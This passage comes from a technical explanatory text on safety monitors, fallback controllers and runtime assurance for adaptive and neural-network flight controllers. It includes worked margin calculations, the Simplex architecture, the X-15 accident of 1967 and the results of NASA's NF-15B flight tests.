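3. The software fades out the learning controller. Over half a second, it multiplies that controller's commands by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 in 40 equal steps. At the same time it fades in the commands of the fallback controller, which was already running in the background.
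4. The fallback controller slows the roll by 40 degrees per second each second until it stops, then levels the wings.

| Step | Duration | Roll during the step | Bank angle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and freezing | 0.1 s | 2° | 45° |
| Fading | 0.5 s | 10° | 55° |
| Fallback controller stops the roll | 0.5 s | 5° | 60° |

The aircraft rolls through 17 degrees after crossing the alarm limit, so that limit can be no higher than 43 degrees. In general, the alarm limit must lie inside the safety limit by at least

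v × (detection time + fading time) + v² / (2a)

where v is the roll rate and a is the deceleration that the fallback controller can achieve. The calculation assumes that the roll gets no faster after the alarm. If the wrong correction is still accelerating the aircraft, the engineers have to use the highest rate it could reach.

At a roll rate of 40 degrees per second, the margin grows from 17 to 44 degrees, and the alarm has to trigger at a bank angle of 16 degrees. A fixed limit of 16 degrees would interrupt ordinary turns, so the alarm limit should depend on the roll rate as well as the bank angle. At the original roll rate, fading over two seconds instead of half a second would also lower the alarm limit, to 13 degrees.

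### Simplex and runtime assurance

This arrangement is an example of the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that has not been fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers and for updating control software while a system runs. Learning controllers suit that original purpose well because they update themselves continually.

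Runtime assurance is the broader term for mechanisms that check an unverified controller's commands during operation and replace or modify the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a system within its limits may already be unable to stay there, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover the system.

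A fallback controller may have little time to take over. In a May 2016 case, the unverified controller was a human, a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that monitors for imminent collisions with the ground rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

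As with the water heater's separate shut-off device, the main advantage for a learning system is that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the weights change. This is true only while the aircraft still responds to the fallback controller as they assumed it would.

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft, in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. ASTM lists this edition as the active one. Several of its provisions correspond to steps in the roll example:

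- The designer sets a trigger threshold that keeps the aircraft within its safety bounds.
- The designer accounts for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- Switching between controllers must not cause harmful jolts.
- The fallback controller's output must be ready at the moment of selection.
- The system may operate only where both the monitor and a fallback controller work.

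The last provision can shrink the usable range considerably. If engineers have verified the monitor up to 30,000 feet and the fallback controller only above 5,000, the learning controller may fly only between those altitudes. The standard also recommends specifying an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between controllers, but it leaves the figures to the designer. It warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller.

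### Safety trips on the X-62A

The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 for testing experimental control software. The Air Current reports that a system dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but left the safety trips unchanged. The trips were in place during a programme that ended with a mock dogfight between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot in September 2023.

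Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, calls a trip "disconcerting" because the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves. In the roll example, the aircraft likewise rolls another 17 degrees after the alarm. Gray says the trips kept every test no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The safety trips check the aircraft's condition rather than how the software computes its commands, so similar trips could also protect an aircraft whose controller's weights change in flight. But these flights relied on an undamaged aircraft and a safety pilot, and a learning controller in service may have neither.

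### Novelty detectors

A limit on the bank angle triggers an alarm only after a wrong correction has moved the aircraft. Researchers working on NASA's F-15 project developed three kinds of monitor that examine the learning more directly, by checking the data going into the network, the learning process and the network's output.

A novelty detector compares incoming data with data from normal flight. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues find the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. A new data point counts as novel if it falls outside the sphere. Normal flight data rarely form a neat sphere, so the software first transforms them so that the boundary can follow their shape.

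The West Virginia University group tested the detector on simulated flights with a different NASA network from the one in the stabilator example. This network learned errors in the estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The simulator produced 20 frames of data a second, each containing four sensor readings and three of these errors. The researchers drew the boundary around 800 frames (40 seconds) of normal flight, then introduced a failure at frame 100 of two shorter runs. The left stabilator stuck at +3 degrees in one run, and the right aileron lost half its surface in the other. The novelty measure reached its highest values after the failure in both runs, and it rose further in the aileron run than in the stabilator run.

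A gust can also produce unusual data. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore used both the size and the duration of a novelty to tell a passing disturbance from a failure. Suppose the novelty measure runs from 0 to 1, and the software, running at 20 frames per second, reports a failure if the measure stays above 0.9 for 3 frames or above 0.6 for 20 frames. It ignores a gust that raises the measure to 0.7 for half a second. It reports a severe failure after 0.15 seconds but takes a second to confirm a moderate one, during which the aircraft in the roll example would roll another 20 degrees.

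The calculation also has to be fast enough to run in flight. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced the growth of its running time from n³ to n<sup>3/2</sup> log n, where n is the number of data points. For 800 points, n³ is about 500 million and n<sup>3/2</sup> log n is below 250,000, although the actual saving also depends on how long each step takes.

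In the 2006 design, the filter removed brief disturbances from the network's training data but kept lasting failures, because the network had to learn from them. Novelty alone is therefore a poor reason to stop learning. The detector can also miss a network that learns badly from familiar data, such as one whose weights drift during steady flight, and it may flag harmless manoeuvres that didn't occur in the 40 seconds of normal flight.

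### Lyapunov monitors

A Lyapunov function, introduced earlier as a way to prove stability, can also be used as a measurement during flight. The West Virginia group calculated four related quantities from the network's internal state. Each compared a different aspect of what the network had learned with the data it was receiving. Values near zero meant that the network represented the data well.

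The four values showed no large spikes before the failures, then jumped at frame 100. They returned to near zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) after the stabilator failure but took longer after the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues point out that the network's output deserves little confidence during this period.

The jump in the values shouldn't trigger the fallback controller, because it also occurs when learning works. An alarm that sounds if the values haven't fallen by a deadline would be more useful, but little time may remain by then. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) develops a method that predicts from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. If it predicts 80 cycles and the network runs 20 per second, recovery would take 4 seconds. That is longer than the 2.9 seconds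 in the time budget, so the software could hand over to the fallback controller immediately instead of waiting for the deadline.

Like the water heater's simulations, these monitors can't tell whether the sensor data are true.

The sensitive stability monitors are also designed for a network that learns from each new frame as it arrives. Some versions of the NASA network collected data in a buffer and learned from it later. The researchers found the monitors unsuitable for those versions and used a validity index instead, a measure of confidence attached to each output. In Liu's experiments, the index indicated where the network fitted poorly because it had too little data or hadn't learned enough.

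### NASA's confidence tool

NASA's own tool estimates how uncertain the network's output is. It uses Bayesian statistics, which treat each weight as a range of more or less probable values instead of a single number. If the tool estimates from the data so far that a weight is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an input of 10 gives an output of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The correct value then lies between about 8 and 12 with 95% probability. Just after a failure, the weight's standard deviation might be 0.4, and the 95% band would run from about 2 to 18. An alarm could sound when the band stays too wide for too long.

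Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, showed the band in three simulated F-15 runs. In each, the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. On the healthy aircraft, the network made a small correction, and the band widened briefly before narrowing again. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the same moment, at a different angle in each run. The corrections were larger and the bands much wider. In the worse case, close to the stability limit, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low.

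Gupta, Guenther and colleagues also simulated a failure of the canards, the small control surfaces in front of the wings, at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band widened sharply when the canards failed but was much narrower during the pilot's later commands, a sign that the network was learning to compensate.

The 95% figure depends on the statistical model, which assumes normally distributed errors. A constant sensor error breaks this assumption, and the band can narrow around a wrong answer. The tool's confidence is also lowest just after a failure, when the pilot most needs the correction.

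### Models that adapt out of their monitor's sight

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor on image classifiers that keep adapting in service without being told the correct answers. The monitor estimates the error rate from the model's own uncertainty and raises an alarm when the average error since the start is clearly above its original level plus a tolerance. Under stated assumptions, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which was 20% in these experiments.

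When the images were severely distorted from the start, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method shown. It did not go off on undistorted images. It also detected a model that had learned too fast and collapsed, assigning every image to the same class. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was unreliable and the alarm failed under severe distortion, so the researchers had to use a different measure.

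An alarm based on the average error rate since the start would respond more slowly after a long period without trouble. If the alarm threshold is 15% and the error rate jumps from 10% to 50% after 1,000 steps, the average passes the threshold only after another 143 steps. Allowing for statistical uncertainty would delay the alarm further. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is costly.

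Adaptation can also conceal a change, as in the earlier example of the weakening tail surface. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models with a learned correction. They introduced a lasting change into the data and ran the same detector on the errors of the original frozen model and those of the adapting model. The detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors, but raised none on the adapting model's errors, because the correction had absorbed the change. Running a frozen copy alongside the learner can therefore help detect changes that no longer show in the learner's own errors.

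The study also found that a guarantee against false alarms can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and one unusual value affected many scores in a row. In a simulation without any real change, a standard test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the target values were independent, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

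Responding to an alarm sometimes made errors worse. After an alarm, the software reset the learner's record of how certain its parameters were, which made the learner adapt faster. In tests where the correct answers arrived immediately, the full response led to runaway errors in 60 of 450 runs. Removing only the reset reduced this to 1 run. With realistically delayed answers, such failures were rare with or without the reset, but errors on the weather data were still lower without it. Speeding up learning after an alarm is risky when the alarm may be false or the new data corrupt, which is a reason to freeze learning first.

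### False alarms

A false alarm removes the learned correction, possibly when the aircraft needs it. If a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours and learning goes wrong once per 100,000 hours, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. False alarms are a nuisance on a healthy aircraft, which the fallback controller can fly, but a single one could cause a damaged aircraft to crash.

The average false alarm rate also understates the problem. Novelty, the Lyapunov values and the width of the confidence band all rise sharply just after damage, even if the network is learning correctly. A monitor could raise very few false alarms over thousands of hours of normal flight and still disconnect the learner after most real failures. Engineers should therefore specify one false alarm rate for normal flight and another for the first seconds after a fault. They can estimate the second only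 by simulating many faults, and the published F-15 examples described above cover only a few.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real failures, a trade-off that Yerramalla measured for the stability monitors. A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive. When a learning monitor sounds, the software could freeze the weights but keep using the existing correction. It would hand over to the fallback controller only when the aircraft itself approaches a limit. This works only if the frozen correction isn't already dangerous, so the second alarm still needs the full margin calculated in the roll example.

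### The disturbance from switching

An abrupt switch can jolt the aircraft because two controllers rarely give the same command. If the learning controller commands 20 and the fallback controller 10, an immediate switch changes the command by 10 in one update, while fading from one to the other over 40 updates changes it by 0.25 per update.

But a mix of two commands can be worse than either one. Suppose a robot is heading for a post, and one controller steers 10 degrees left while the other steers 10 degrees right. Halfway through the fade, the robot drives straight at the post. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe this kind of cancellation as one reason engineers find it hard to prove that continuous blending is safe. Hard switching is easier to analyse but causes a jolt,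 so a short fade is often a compromise.

The system may also switch back and forth between the two controllers. The fallback controller brings the aircraft just inside the alarm limit, then the learner takes over and pushes it out again. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for returning control to the learner, such as 20 degrees of bank if the alarm is at 43, and a minimum time before the learner may resume. They should also require evidence that the cause has gone, because the learner will make the same mistake again if the faulty sensor is still connected.

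In Mao, Cai and Sha's *Real-DRL* (2025), a reinforcement learner keeps learning on a real four-legged robot. The learner may operate only within a stated fraction of the safety limits, which leaves a buffer for delays. In the roll example, that fraction would be 43/60, or about 0.72. When the robot reaches this inner boundary, a physics-based controller takes over for a limited period and then hands control back. The learner trains on the commands this controller used to restore safety, and it uses more of these examples when the robot is closer to its limits.

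### Fallbacks for damaged aircraft

The hardest objection is that switching to the fallback controller can make the aircraft respond less well. In the stabilator example, a controller designed for a healthy aircraft delivers only 5 when the pilot commands 10, and the aircraft also rolls. If the network has reached a weight of 0.8 when an alarm sounds, the aircraft delivers 9, and switching to the fallback controller would reduce that to 5. The alarm may also have to sound earlier, as in the formation-flight example, because a damaged aircraft can need longer to recover.

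In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. He argues that nobody could certify an automatic switch from a conventional controller to an adaptive one when an aircraft is damaged, and that pilots would never use a manual switch. He finds Simplex attractive for the more modest purpose of letting a learning controller improve the efficiency of a healthy aircraft while crude but safe controllers protect it. For a badly damaged aircraft, he suggests removing that protection as a last resort, but someone or something must still decide when to remove it, which brings back the switching problem.

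One option is to freeze the learner at its last trusted weights instead of discarding what it has learned. The software saves the weights at regular intervals and, after an alarm, restores a set from before the trouble began. If the monitor can take 0.5 seconds to detect bad learning, that set must have been saved at least 0.5 seconds before the alarm. Restoring saved weights helps if the network adapted well for a minute and then went wrong. But if the alarm comes 0.3 seconds after the jam, the restored weights predate the jam and contain no correction for it.

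Restoring the weights from release has the same drawback. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found that fixed schedules can also reset image classifiers too early or too late. Its method resets only when the model's predictions concentrate on too few classes, and it resets more layers when this collapse is worse. A partial reset preserves more learning but creates an untested combination of weights.

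Another option is to prepare several fallback controllers. Jäger and colleagues calculate in advance the conditions from which each controller can recover a wheeled robot, then select a controller during operation. The selection took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case is less than a tenth of the robot's control cycle, but it would take up a third of the cycle at the F-15's update rate. There may be no suitable controller for unexpected damage, a limitation shared by safe weight sets prepared for particular kinds of damage.

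Mao and colleagues also reject the assumption that a fixed fallback controller stays safe when the real system differs greatly from its model, so they patch their physics-based controller in real time. The patches may let it handle a wider range of conditions, but the trusted controller is no longer fixed, and engineers have to verify the procedure that changes it.

For each kind of damage it covers, a requirement should name the controller that takes over and the limits within which tests or proofs have shown that this controller can recover the aircraft. If no fallback controller has been shown to recover the aircraft from a given kind of damage, the engineers should compare the available options in simulation, including keeping the learner active, and decide before flight which one the software will use.

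## What flight tests of adaptive controllers showed

Engineers can compare fallback options in simulation, but a flight test also exposes the controller to real delays, an aircraft structure that flexes and a pilot who is learning too. One of the earliest adaptive controllers flew 65 times on a rocket plane, and the pilot died on the last flight.

### The gain changer on the X-15

The X-15 was dropped from a bomber at 45,000 feet and climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to act on. On the way down, the air thickened quickly, so the same surface movement had a much stronger effect. A fixed gain high enough for thin air could make the aircraft unstable in dense air.

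Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Honeywell. It had no neural network and adjusted only three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each gain multiplied the difference between the desired and the measured rate of rotation. A gain computer filtered the commands to the control surfaces, kept the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear, and followed a simple rule:

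- While the oscillation was smaller than a set threshold, the gain rose.
- While it was larger, the gain fell.

The X-15's adaptive controller adjusted its gain to find and hold the critical value, at which the system just begins to oscillate. It did this without measuring airspeed or altitude. During re-entry it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system did. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots rated the two systems about equally except in thin air, where they preferred the adaptive one.

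The gains were not near their critical values most of the time. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could resemble an oscillation and lower the gains when the aircraft needed them high. During re-entry, play in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, so the gains stayed at their maximum while the control surfaces became more effective. Large, slow commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the signal that should have lowered the gains.

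An excessively high gain was especially dangerous because the control surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second. When the controller commanded faster movement, the surfaces lagged behind, and the lag sustained the oscillation. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so pitch commands that saturated them could leave no capacity for roll control. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

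### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on a high-altitude research mission. The times in the table come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time since launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of an experiment on the wingtip begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
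| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft is near its peak altitude of over 260,000 feet |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
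| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller begins driving the surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

The adaptive controller was one of several causes of the accident. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment that caused the electrical disturbance. Ground controllers saw erratic data and knew about the warning lights, yet kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. His main attitude display had two modes, and he probably read one as if it were the other. According to NASA, the accident board blamed the drift in heading on distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

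The controller's part in the final break-up is clearer. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from the oscillating control surfaces. Adams had already recovered from the spin, but nobody can know whether he would have recovered from the dive.

The safeguard was manual. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive controller when he took direct control of the rockets, 92 seconds before the oscillation began, but he apparently forgot under a very high workload. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it then would probably have prevented the oscillation. This is a strong argument for an automatic trigger. Software could have detected the control surfaces moving back and forth at their speed limit well within the 17 seconds before the break-up, and switched to low fixed gains.

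When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the X-15 accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), it was still the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few such vehicles had flown, so this is weak evidence about how safe the controllers are.

### A redesigned controller in simulation

To test whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky built a simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin, while the adaptive gains oscillated. Some details differed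 from the real flight. For example, the simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the aircraft never came out of the spin.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a new design. A fixed controller, tuned at ten points along the planned flight, provided most of the control, and an adaptive part added a correction. The design limited the size of the adaptive weights. The learning signal excluded any error that arose only because a control surface had reached its limit, since learning can't correct such an error. With the same fault, the redesigned controller completed the flight, although it kept the surfaces at or near their limits for long periods.

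The simulation is too limited to support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. Nobody had measured the 80% loss of effectiveness. They chose it because it could have produced the known events, and they designed the new controller specifically to cope with lost effectiveness. The simulated loss was permanent, whereas the real disturbance lasted less than three minutes. An automatic control loop replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the misread display. The new design also had more measurements and a stronger fixed controller, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better adaptation.

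### How NASA tested learning on the NF-15B

In 2006 NASA began flying its second-generation neural controller, the one with 23 weights described at the start, on the NF-15B. Two pilots judged the aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, first healthy, then with a simulated fault, and finally with the fault and learning switched on. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report two kinds of fault:

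- The software froze the left stabilator at its trim position, the angle it needs for steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it.
- The software changed how the canards respond to the angle of attack. They normally move in a way that keeps the aircraft stable. A multiplier of 1 left their movement unchanged, 0 held them still, and a negative value moved them the wrong way.

The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target with a gun sight in a 3 g turn. They rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. The band from 1 to 3 is satisfactory, 4 to 6 means the handling needs improvement, and 7 to 9 means it has major deficiencies. The pilots used a separate scale to rate the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it. A 1 on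 that scale means no such tendency. NASA wanted learning to improve the handling of a faulty aircraft by one whole Cooper-Harper band.

The tests had several safeguards. The software limited each weight, and the floating limiter restricted the network's commands. Pilots had three ways to disengage the system and tested disengagement during turns and rolls before the rated tasks. The team started with mild faults before trying more severe ones. It flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads no higher than 70% of the structural design limit, although the measured load on the ailerons occasionally reached 84%. In formation, the pilots kept a wider distance than normal in case the system disconnected unexpectedly.

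The limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, but it disconnected the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. All the transients from switching the system on and off were mild.

### Results with the jammed stabilator

The table shows the ratings for precise formation flying. With a healthy aircraft, both pilots gave this task a 2.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Handling without learning | Handling with learning | Oscillation without learning | Oscillation with learning |
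|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

Learning helped Pilot A with the −2 degree jam. The pilot no longer noticed the unwanted roll and said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like it did without the jam. Flight data support this. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that the learned weights made the aircraft respond faster in pitch and reduced the roll caused by pitch commands by about 30%.

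With the same jam, Pilot B experienced an oscillation in roll and gave a rating of 7. Ratings for the gun-sight task were also inconsistent. Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator at trim, but Pilot B's rating for precise tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6 with the −2 degree jam. The same learning rule produced different weights for the two pilots because the weights depend on how the pilot flies.

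The pilots were adapting as well. With learning off, Pilot A rated the jam at trim a 5 at first and a better 3 on a later day. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the roll. A standard formula applied to the response measured in flight predicted an average rating of 8.4 for this fault with learning off, but the pilots gave it 3 to 6. Their ratings left little room for the network to show an improvement. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly the severe faults without first practising on the mild ones.

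### Why the aircraft oscillated in roll

To find the cause, the engineers put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. For Pilot B's flight with the −2 degree jam, two weights mattered most.

In the pitch network, a weight that fed roll commands into pitch had grown to 0.33. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the aircraft's roll response. Setting the weight to zero in the model restored a normal roll response but brought back the unwanted pitching.

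Changing the other weight, in the roll network, could have solved the problem without this drawback. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored the desired roll response. In flight, it had hardly changed since the jam because the network did not learn from errors inside its dead zone. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed within that range even during the oscillation.

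This is an example of the conflict between ignoring noise and correcting real errors. It also shows that a small tracking error doesn't guarantee good handling, since the pilot gave a rating of 7 to an oscillation that counted as negligible in the learning rule.

### NASA's explanation and the revised controller

Burken and colleagues trace the need for large dead zones to the choice of inputs. The pitch and roll networks each had an input that included the output of the fixed controller's error correction, which the software calculated from the same error that drove the learning. In an invented example where the input is twice the error, an error of +3 gives an input of +6, and an error of −3 gives an input of −6. The product of error and input is 18 in both cases. The weight therefore grows in the same direction whether the error is positive or negative, much as sensor disturbances pushed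 a weight in one direction in the experiment by Rohrs and colleagues.

A delay of four or five updates, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, between the network's computer and the flight computer made this worse by causing tracking errors that no weight could remove. The errors made the weight grow, and the higher weight led to oscillations that produced more error. The engineers contained this growth with weight limits and large dead zones, which blocked some of the learning the damaged aircraft needed.

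Each input also had its own dead zone. With the jammed stabilator, one dead zone in the roll network blocked almost all of the error signal while another passed almost all of it, so some weights adapted without the others.

The revised controller made five changes:

- **Inputs:** the networks received the desired and measured motion of the aircraft instead of the output of the error correction.
- **Dead zones:** each axis had a single, smaller dead zone. In roll, the network ignored errors of up to 2 degrees per second.
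- **Yaw:** the yaw network learned from errors in the sideslip angle, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side.
- **Adaptation gain:** the gain fell when the inputs were large. In a simple case with one input, the software divides the gain by 1 + input², so an input of 3 reduces the gain to a tenth.
- **Weight decay:** at each update, the software multiplied the old weights by a number slightly below 1, so that unneeded weights shrank.

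Weight decay can also erase a useful correction. If each update multiplied the weights by 0.999, a value chosen for illustration, a weight that received no new learning would lose half its value in about 693 updates, or 8.7 seconds. The controller would have to relearn part of the correction after a period of steady flight.

Burken and colleagues compared the controllers while the left stabilator was jammed at its trim position. In the rolling manoeuvre, the aircraft banked from one side to the other.

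| Controller | Largest roll-rate error in the rolling manoeuvre | Average rating for precise formation flying |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | About 14° per second | 4 |
| Original learning controller | About the same or worse | 5 |
| Revised learning controller | 7° per second | 3 |

The revised controller performed better than no learning in both comparisons. The averages come from only a few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more. They had also redesigned the controller after studying this same fault in flight. The result is therefore good evidence that engineers can correct a known weakness, but much weaker evidence of how the controller would handle a new fault.

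### Results with the canard change

Learning helped more clearly when the fault made the aircraft less stable in pitch. With a canard multiplier of −0.5, Pilot A's rating for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2 and Pilot B's from 4 to 2. The tendency to oscillate that Pilot A had noticed in formation disappeared. In the gun-sight task, Pilot B found the aircraft slightly better in pitch but worse in roll. The fault was milder than the simulator had predicted, which again limited how much learning could help.

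In later flights, NASA moved the multiplier as far as −1.75 without learning and −1.5 with it. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the stability margins. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels to the percentage by which the control loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without learning | Gain margin with learning | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
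|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At −1.5, learning more than doubled both margins. This improvement is the clearest benefit in the NF-15B results, and it doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion. The figures are for the aircraft after a long series of turns, rolls and other manoeuvres that gave the network data to learn from, so they don't show how stable the aircraft was in the first seconds after the fault.

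After the first series at −1.5, the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weights didn't settle, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but the loop's gain had risen, which reduced the margin against further increases and risked exciting vibrations in the structure. A pilot wouldn't normally make such a sweep, but Bosworth warns that gusts or abrupt manoeuvres might have a similar effect.

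The learning rule contained no measure of stability. Reducing the tracking error improved the stability margins at first, but past some point further reductions in the error reduced them. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning rule, or letting the software adapt the desired response to what the damaged aircraft can achieve. The second option would need its own limit, because the software could also reduce the error by setting a target response with poor handling.

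### Reinforcement learning on business jets

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have since flown online reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. Pilots on board could disengage the learner and fly the aircraft themselves. A 2026 study of a larger jet, the Citation X, covered 64 flight conditions, but only in simulation.

### Recovery times and unplanned faults

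The NF-15B flights suggest roughly how long learning takes with a pilot in control. In a typical formation flight with a jammed stabilator, the weights changed abruptly when the fault began, then moved little until the pilot started tracking about 30 seconds later. They changed again as the pilot flew more aggressively and settled after about 60 seconds. In another flight, Pilot A noticed a clear improvement after the first 30 seconds in formation, about when the recorded weights changed.

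Tens of seconds would far exceed the 2.9-second deadline in the time budget. But the NF-15B was flyable without learning, so it did not need to recover sooner, and part of that time passed before the pilot made any movements the controller could learn from. The weights also settled in some flights where the aircraft handled poorly, so settled weights are not enough to show recovery.

Training the network before a task might shorten the wait. NASA's pilots sometimes did this by making a series of pitch movements before the gun-sight task. With the −4 degree jam, the movements improved Pilot A's rating for precise tracking from 5 to 3, but with the −2 degree jam, the rating for getting onto the target worsened from 3 to 5. People writing requirements therefore can't assume that more training input always helps.

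To measure recovery time, engineers would need a fixed definition of recovery and the same commands in every run. The NF-15B couldn't inject programmed frequency sweeps, so its pilots made them by hand, and no pilot can repeat a manoeuvre exactly. An automated test could freeze the stabilator, apply identical stick commands with and without learning, and measure the time until the roll-rate error stayed below, say, 2 degrees per second. Engineers would still need tests with pilots to find oscillations like Pilot B's.

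There were also far too few flights to support a reliability figure. Pilots flew six formation tests with the original learning controller and a jammed stabilator, and the roll oscillation occurred in two of the tests. Even if all six had gone well and had been a random sample of relevant faults, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 39% of such faults cause trouble.

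NASA chose the faults in advance, rehearsed them in a simulator and ruled out larger stabilator jams because a sudden disengagement could have been too violent. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that the controller needed significant tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Pilots could also return to the conventional controller and a working stabilator at any time. They wouldn't have that option in an aircraft with real damage, so these flights can't show what a learning controller would do with a fault that nobody had planned.
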